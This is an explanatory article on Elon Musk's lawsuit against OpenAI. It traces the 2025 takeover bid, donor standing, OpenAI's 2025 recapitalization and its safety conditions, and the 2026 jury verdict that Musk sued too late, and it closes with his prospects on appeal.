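On 10 February 2025, while the judge was still considering the injunction, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer of $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The bidders included xAI and several investment firms. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later.

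OpenAI countersued on 9 April, accusing Musk and xAI of unfair competition and of interfering with its business relationships. It called the offer a sham. The offer letter came with no evidence of financing, and one backer, Ron Baron, said on television that he had committed only $5 million. OpenAI also alleged that the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in an Iain Banks science fiction novel. It asked the court to stop Musk's "campaign of harassment" and hold him responsible for the damage. Gonzalez Rogers put these counterclaims into a later phase of the case, so she had not ruled on them when the 2026 trial began.

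The offer may have been useful to Musk even if he never expected OpenAI to accept. A charity's directors cannot let its assets go for less than they are worth, and a public bid gave regulators a figure to compare with what the nonprofit received in the restructuring. His lawyer said that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was, which fits this reading. But the offer was awkward for a donor who said that charitable assets must never pass into private hands. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the bid undermined his claim of irreparable harm, and it soon hurt him more seriously with California's attorney general.

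### Who may enforce a charity's purpose

A charity has no shareholders who can sue when its directors fail in their duties, and the public it serves is too large and ill-defined a group to do so. The state attorney general therefore normally enforces those duties. OpenAI answers to two attorneys general because it is incorporated in Delaware and based in California.

California law lets a few other people sue over self-dealing, meaning transactions in which a charity's directors have a material financial interest. They are the charity itself, its current members, directors and officers, and anyone the attorney general appoints as a "relator" to bring the case. Musk and Zilis tried to sue as members, but Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim because neither was still one. Musk had lost the right to sue, along with his vote, when he resigned in February 2018. Zilis had been a member during all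 three of the larger Microsoft deals but left in March 2023.

They also asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for relator status, but his office refused on 14 April 2025. His deputy Caitlin Noble wrote that a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome, whereas Musk apparently "seeks the charitable assets for his own use", as quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the request. In June the office declined to reconsider, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

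That left Musk's argument that he could sue as a donor. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court extended the right to people with a "sufficient special interest", such as trustees, because relying on the attorney general alone was impractical. The court still wanted to protect charities from harassing suits by the public.

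Donors' right to sue remained less clear, and legal scholars' view of it had changed. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements. Its 1959 Restatement of trusts said that a settlor, the person who creates a trust, could not sue to enforce a charitable one without some special interest. The 2012 version says that a settlor can, on the grounds that society should honour donors' reasonable expectations and that charitable trusts need better enforcement.

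Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer rule, discussing it briefly in March 2025 and at length in January 2026. She also relied on a 2005 California case in which a donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The university did not appoint a qualified surgeon, and the court let the donor sue.

The UCLA case only partly matches Musk's. That donor's gift had agreed terms, including which medical schools would get the money if UCLA failed to comply, while Musk had only emails and his own testimony. Treating him as a settlor before anyone had decided whether a trust existed was also somewhat circular, because if he had given the money for OpenAI's general purposes, there was no trust and he had no right to sue as its settlor. Fortune (2025) reported in March that the trust question would also decide his standing, and this was still true after the judge's longer ruling.

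OpenAI argued that Musk had made general donations to a charity whose mission he liked. Gonzalez Rogers answered with an example from the Restatement: money given to a hospital for medical research can create a trust, even though research is part of what the hospital does. In the same way, she reasoned, Musk could have given money to a nonprofit, open-source lab on condition that it stay nonprofit and open-source. This reasoning is generous to donors, since nearly everyone who gives to a charity expects it to remain one. It also made it more important to establish whether Musk had actually set a condition or only assumed it.

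OpenAI also argued that Musk had no personal injury to sue over because he had given through donor-advised funds and YC's charitable arm, which owned the money before OpenAI did. It cited *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 appeals ruling that a donor could not sue his own fund over excessive fees. Gonzalez Rogers distinguished the cases because Pinkert had no right to advise on how the fund paid its fees, whereas Musk had a right to recommend grants, had used it to direct money to OpenAI, and was suing the charity that received the money. She added that ruling against him would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce.

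Her practical point is strong, because so many wealthy donors use these funds. But she did not fully explain how a donor who had given up ownership of the money could still attach conditions when the fund passed it on. A federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and another court could reasonably disagree.

### Which claims survived

On 1 May 2025, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) dismissed some of Musk's claims in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. At this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts would support a claim. She ruled that the emails were not an express contract, but that the parties' conduct might show an implied one. She dismissed the California false advertising claim partly because Musk had helped write the launch statement that he said had misled him.

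OpenAI then asked her to rule for it without a trial on the four claims it still faced in the first phase. She refused on 15 January 2026. The table shows what happened to the main claims.

| Claim | What Musk had to prove | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Express contract | An agreement in words, which he kept and OpenAI broke, causing him harm | Judge dismissed it in May 2025 |
| Implied contract | The same, with the agreement shown by conduct | Musk chose unjust enrichment instead in October 2025 |
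| Breach of charitable trust | He meant to create a trust, with specific property and a charitable purpose, and OpenAI broke its terms | Went to trial |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI received a benefit at his expense and unfairly kept it | Went to trial against OpenAI; judge rejected it against Microsoft in January 2026 |
| Fraud | A knowingly false statement or promise, meant to make him rely on it, on which he reasonably relied and lost | Judge sent it to trial; Musk dropped it in April 2026 |
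| Constructive fraud | A relationship of trust that OpenAI abused by an act or concealment, on which he relied and lost | Judge sent it to trial; Musk dropped it in April 2026 |
| Aiding a breach of duty (Microsoft) | Microsoft knew of the breach and gave substantial help | Went to trial |
| Racketeering | The defendants ran OpenAI through a pattern of specified crimes | Judge dismissed it in May 2025 and let him try again; it was gone by January 2026 |
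| Antitrust | Microsoft and OpenAI unlawfully restrained competition | Judge postponed most of it to a second phase |

The January ruling left a jury to consider whether Musk had attached conditions to his donations, whether he had relied on the assurances of 2017 and 2018, and when he should have discovered the alleged wrong. In ruling on Microsoft, Gonzalez Rogers relied partly on Scott's 2018 email and on notes of a 2020 meeting in which executives discussed "effectively owning" what she took to be OpenAI.

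Musk withdrew both fraud claims days before the trial (Mealey's, *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial*, 2026). Brockman's journal had been the best evidence for them. Without those claims, Musk no longer had to prove that he had believed the assurances, which would have been hard after he testified that he suspected a swindle in 2017.

### Whether the suit changed OpenAI

On 5 May 2025, four days after the judge let much of Musk's case proceed, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation. The announcement met one of Musk's main objections, which others had also raised.

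The consumer group Public Citizen had asked California to review OpenAI's nonprofit status before Musk first sued. It then used his complaint to press its case in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. In December 2024, Meta, another competitor, asked Bonta to stop the conversion, according to The Markup (2025).

On 11 April 2025, Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed a brief in Musk's case on behalf of twelve former OpenAI employees. They argued that OpenAI would "fundamentally violate its mission" if the nonprofit gave up control, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit*. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her. Less than two weeks after the filing, a group including former staff and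 the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell published an open letter against the restructuring, Fortune reported.

The attorneys general had the most power. OpenAI needed California's approval, and it had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion funding round, so the attorneys general could delay or block the restructuring without winning a lawsuit. OpenAI's board said it had changed course after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The board had an obvious reason not to credit Musk, but its explanation fits what each party could do.

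OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new OpenAI Group PBC, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest. The recapitalization removed the cap on profits, so the foundation exchanged its claim to everything above the cap for a fixed share, plus a right to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. At OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion, the foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion. This was more than Musk had offered in February, but OpenAI's value had risen a great deal since then, so the comparison does not show whether his bid raised the price.

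The attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions that included several on safety:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
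- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, must not sit on the company's board.

The committee's power to halt a release resembles the rule that Altman proposed to Musk in November 2015 and that OpenAI left out of its bylaws. The committee's power is arguably stronger, because two state regulators now have an interest in making sure OpenAI respects it. Its main weakness is that most of the foundation's directors can also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee.

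Musk probably had some effect on the outcome. His suit made the founders' emails public, led a judge to state that an unlawful conversion would harm the public, and made it riskier for OpenAI to remove the nonprofit's control. Regulators and campaigners could use all of this, and Public Citizen did. But the court refused to stop the restructuring, California refused to work with him, and others had raised the same objection before he did. He had less effect on the safety conditions, since his claims were about nonprofit status and open source. OpenAI did not have to open-source its models, and Musk continued his suit.

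## The 2026 trial, the verdict and the appeal

Nine jurors took their seats in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk had already dropped his fraud claims, which left three claims to be heard. After three weeks of evidence about what the founders had promised one another, the jurors decided the case on how long Musk had waited to sue.

### What Musk asked for

Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's nonprofit of breaching a charitable trust, and Microsoft of aiding the breach. He also accused Altman, Brockman, the nonprofit and OpenAI Group PBC of unjust enrichment. Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into two parts. The jury would hear the evidence on liability, and she would decide any remedies. The jury was advisory, so its verdict would not bind her.

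Musk sought up to about $134 billion. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, estimated that Musk accounted for 50–75% of OpenAI's value. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Wazzan based this on Musk's share of the early funding, his non-monetary help, his stake in xAI, and the equity he would have held under a share table the founders drew up in 2017. His estimate came to between $78.8 billion and $135 billion, at least 2,000 times what Musk gave.

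The 2017 share table was an awkward basis for valuing Musk's gift to a charity, because it showed the stake he would have had in a company that the founders never created. Gonzalez Rogers let Wazzan testify, ruling that the objections concerned how much weight his method deserved. But after hearing him in May, she said, "Your analysis seems to be devoid of connection to the underlying facts," as quoted in *Elon Musk said Sam Altman ‘stole’ a non-profit* (2026).

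In April Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit, that Altman lose his seat on its board, that Brockman be removed from his job, and that the for-profit conversion be undone. Asking for the money to go to the nonprofit made his case more coherent, since a donor who enforces a charitable trust is supposed to recover assets for the charity. It also answered California's objection from a year earlier that he seemed to want those assets for himself.

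### Evidence about the promise

Musk's best new evidence that his gifts came with a condition was a 2015 text exchange with Altman. Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, and Musk answered that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). These messages connect the money to the organisation's form more directly than the founding emails do. But Musk did not say what the wrong direction would be, and Altman did not promise that the nonprofit would never own a large business.

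Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. His team pointed to Brockman's $30 billion stake in the for-profit and to Altman's holdings, worth more than $1.65 billion, in companies that had made multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI, such as Helion Energy and Cerebras.

Hours of the trial dealt with November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman for a lack of candour and took him back within days. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified by video that he had created distrust among senior executives, though she had still wanted him to stay as chief executive. This was relevant to whether jurors should believe Altman, but it had little bearing on what he had promised eight years earlier and none on when Musk should have sued.

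OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a trust, and that the nonprofit was one of the best funded in the world, with a stake in the company worth roughly $200 billion. They also raised Musk's own use of charitable resources. Brockman testified that in 2017 Musk asked him to bring OpenAI researchers, including Sutskever and Karpathy, to Tesla for a few weeks to help its self-driving team. "It was pretty clear that was not something we could say no to," he said. A second person familiar with the episode told TechCrunch that Tesla never reimbursed OpenAI. Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, said such an arrangement would not be legal and called it "a bit rich" for Musk to sue over a charitable trust.

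### Counting back from the lawsuit

A statute of limitations is a deadline for suing. For claims like Musk's, the period starts when the plaintiff knows of the wrong, or has enough reason for suspicion that a reasonable investigation would uncover it. The jurors therefore had to decide what Musk knew, or should have known, before each claim's cut-off date, which was the date he filed minus the time allowed for that claim.

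| Claim | Defendants | Filed | Time allowed | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI's nonprofit | 5 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | The same three and OpenAI Group PBC | 5 August 2024 | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding the breach | Microsoft | 14 November 2024 | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026) gives August 2021 as the cut-off for both claims against OpenAI, but the limitation period for unjust enrichment is shorter. Counting from Musk's first suit, filed on 29 February 2024, would not have helped him much, because it would have moved the three-year cut-off back only to the end of February 2021, and the most damaging evidence is older than that.

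In December 2018 Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that raising several hundred million dollars would not be enough and they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". On 6 March 2019 Altman emailed him the draft announcement of the capped-profit company. Altman wrote that the company had already raised its first round and was discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment, and he asked for Musk's advice on that investment. Microsoft's first $1 billion investment was public knowledge that July.

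In September 2020, after OpenAI licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, Musk posted that this seemed "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. He stopped paying OpenAI's rent the same month, almost eleven months before the earliest cut-off.

Musk answered that a small for-profit serving a charity is acceptable and that he learned only later how large this one had become. He testified that he saw no reason to sue in 2019 because the caps on investors' returns were compatible with a nonprofit, according to Finet's *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*. When OpenAI's lawyers asked why he had not sued in 2020, he said Altman had reassured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. He said he discovered the for-profit's scale in late 2022, when he heard that Microsoft was about to invest $10 billion and concluded that it must expect a large return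 to invest so much. He texted Altman that October to complain about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation. In February 2023 he posted that OpenAI had become a "maximum-profit company" effectively controlled by Microsoft, and he hired lawyers that year to investigate his claims.

If the jurors had accepted late 2022 as the date of discovery, all three claims would have been in time. Musk also argued that the breach was not complete until the 2023 deal. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) describes that deal as removing the profit caps, which overstates its effect, because OpenAI did not abolish the caps until October 2025.

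OpenAI replied that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017, that it had spent the money years before the cut-off, and that it had announced the for-profit in 2019. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk had never told him that the investments broke any commitment.

Musk's best point was the one Gonzalez Rogers had made in January, that there was no evidence Altman had told him how much of the lab had moved into the for-profit. A donor could reasonably accept a subsidiary that raised money but object to one that took over the whole lab. But what Musk could have found out also matters legally. OpenAI's 2019 announcement said that its first investors could make up to 100 times their money, and Altman had told him that billions more might follow. The strongest evidence against Musk on this point is his own 2020 post saying that a large company had captured OpenAI.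 Someone who believed that about a charity he had funded would have good reason to ask how it happened, and Musk had the money and connections to find out.

### The verdict

The lawyers finished their closing arguments on Thursday 14 May, and the jury began deliberating the following Monday morning. While the jury deliberated, Gonzalez Rogers started the hearing on remedies. Wazzan had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to say the jury had reached a verdict.

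The jurors had taken less than two hours and were unanimous. They answered two of the eight questions on the form, finding that Musk had sued too late both for breach of charitable trust and for unjust enrichment. Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, explains that under the form's instructions those two answers ended their work. They therefore did not decide:

- whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, and whether anyone had breached it;
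- whether the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves;
- whether Microsoft had helped with a breach;
- whether Musk had delayed unreasonably in a way that harmed the defendants, a separate defence called laches;
- whether Musk had "unclean hands", meaning that his own misconduct in the same affair should bar his claims. OpenAI based this defence on his efforts to hire away its staff for a rival AI business.

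The verdict form shows that the jury never reached the claim against Microsoft, although the Daily Journal reports that it also found for Microsoft on the deadline. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed that claim herself, along with the other two. She accepted the verdict immediately. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes her as saying, "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," and she added that a substantial amount of evidence supported it.

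Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it "substantive" and said the jury had found that Musk held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Savitt overstated the verdict, because the jurors answered no question about why Musk had waited. Musk also overstated his case, because deadlines let people rely on arrangements that nobody has challenged. Between 2019 and 2024, Microsoft committed billions of dollars to OpenAI and employees took shares in it, on the assumption that its structure was lawful, so a court would have found it much easier to undo the for-profit in 2020 than in 2026.

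Musk also said the ruling created "a precedent to loot charities", but it is much narrower because it concerns only a donor's deadline to sue. California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust.

### Motive, xAI and AI safety

OpenAI said Musk delayed because he had no interest in suing until he had a competing company. He founded xAI in March 2023 and sued less than a year later. Before the trial, he asked Gonzalez Rogers to keep out evidence about xAI. She mostly refused, calling his involvement in the company "highly relevant" because his credibility and financial incentives were at issue.

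On 30 April, Savitt asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning trained its own models to imitate them. Musk answered "Partly." He said AI companies generally did this and that it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. The admission showed that his business had benefited from the company he was suing, but it was irrelevant to whether OpenAI had broken a promise in 2019.

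Musk told the jury that the case was simple and that "it's not OK to steal a charity," according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*. He said he had been deceived and that the board had noticed the same dishonesty when it fired Altman in 2023.

Musk probably felt wronged and also saw a business advantage in suing. He complained to Altman in October 2022, about five months before he founded xAI, so he did not invent the grievance to help his company. He also asked for the damages to go to the nonprofit, which someone suing for money would not do. But removing Altman and undoing the restructuring would have badly hurt OpenAI, xAI's main competitor, and Musk sued only after founding xAI. He had also built xAI as a for-profit, and in 2025 he offered to buy the nonprofit's assets.

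The two sides accused each other of neglecting AI safety, but Gonzalez Rogers kept most of that argument out. Musk's expert on the subject was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In her pretrial order, she allowed him to testify that AI was powerful, that it carried substantial risks without more work on controlling it, and that companies had strong incentives to pursue AGI despite those risks. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic, because it relied on other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction, which he had neither analysed nor adopted.

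During the trial, the judge ruled that extinction risk was outside the case, and she did not let the lawyers respond when jurors sent in questions about AI safety. With the jury out of the room, she called the trial "a gigantic irony", since Musk was building a for-profit company in the same field as the one he said was dangerous. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial".

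Her ruling followed from how Musk had framed his claims. He said he had attached two conditions to his gifts, and neither concerned safety. The jury also did not hear about OpenAI's most concrete safety commitments, which it made in an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. Gonzalez Rogers excluded the agreement at Musk's request because nobody from the attorney general's office would be there for his lawyers to cross-examine.

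### The appeal

Musk announced on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports only this announcement, although its headline suggests that he had already appealed. Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed the claims orally and said a short written ruling would follow. As of early December 2026, published reports do not establish that Musk has filed the appeal.

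Musk can still appeal, but normally only after the trial judge has disposed of every claim in the case. The verdict left unresolved the antitrust claims that Gonzalez Rogers had postponed and OpenAI's counterclaims over his takeover bid and alleged harassment. She can enter a separate judgment on the claims she has tried, which would allow an earlier appeal. Musk would then usually have 30 days to file.

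Musk's companies have brought separate cases against OpenAI. In June a San Francisco judge dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an xAI engineer to steal them, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in July, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. In Texas, xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, was still pursuing antitrust claims against OpenAI in September after settling with Apple.

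Musk's appeal would be difficult because the jury decided a question of fact. In an unrelated case, Santa Barbara Superior Court (2023) set out the California rule that the judge decides which limitation period applies, but the trier of fact normally decides whether a plaintiff was diligent in discovering the facts. For this reason, Gonzalez Rogers had refused before trial to dismiss the case as filed too late. Appeals judges do not hear witnesses again. They leave a trial judge's factual findings alone unless they are firmly convinced that the judge made a mistake, even if they would have decided differently. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* suggests that the appeal may depend on when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed. That would make it hard for Musk to win, since it is mostly the factual question he has already lost.

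Musk would have a better chance arguing that the trial court made an error of law, which appeals judges examine afresh. His most promising argument is probably that the later deals were separate wrongs. In August 2021, he could not have known about an investment that Microsoft made in January 2023. California courts sometimes treat each breach of a continuing duty as a new claim with its own deadline. Under that approach, he could sue over the 2023 deal and the 2025 recapitalization even if he was too late to challenge the 2019 company. OpenAI would answer that the later deals only continued a change it had announced in 2019. Musk would also generally need to show that his lawyers had raised the point at trial.

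Musk could also argue for a limitation period of four years instead of three. That would move the first cut-off to 5 August 2020, before the GPT-3 licence and his post about Microsoft capturing OpenAI. But the emails of 2018 and 2019 would still predate the cut-off, so he might lose anyway.

The advisory jury makes it harder to challenge how Gonzalez Rogers instructed the jurors. In *In Re: Glen Littleton v. Elon Musk*, an earlier case that a Tesla shareholder brought against Musk, the Ninth Circuit said it reviews afresh whether jury instructions misstated the law, and reverses if they did unless the error was probably harmless. But the law professor Shari Diamond says in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeals judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's own decision, so a bad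 instruction would matter mainly if she had made the same mistake in reaching it.

This gives Musk a possible argument about the judge's reasoning. He accused her of using the jury as a "fig leaf" in a post that he later deleted. The more serious complaint is that a judge with an advisory jury must make her own findings, but she had said she would accept whatever the jurors decided. Her written ruling could fix the problem by explaining which evidence persuaded her. If it did not, the likely remedy would be an order to explain her reasoning more fully.

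The judge's rulings on evidence give Musk weaker grounds for appeal. He wanted to use a former OpenAI executive's posts from May 2024 to show that he had no reason to discover the change sooner. She excluded them because Musk had already said he reached his conclusion and hired lawyers in 2023.

Even a successful appeal would probably only send the case back to the trial court in Oakland. Musk would still have to prove that his gifts created a trust and that OpenAI broke its terms. He would then have to overcome the defences of laches and unclean hands.
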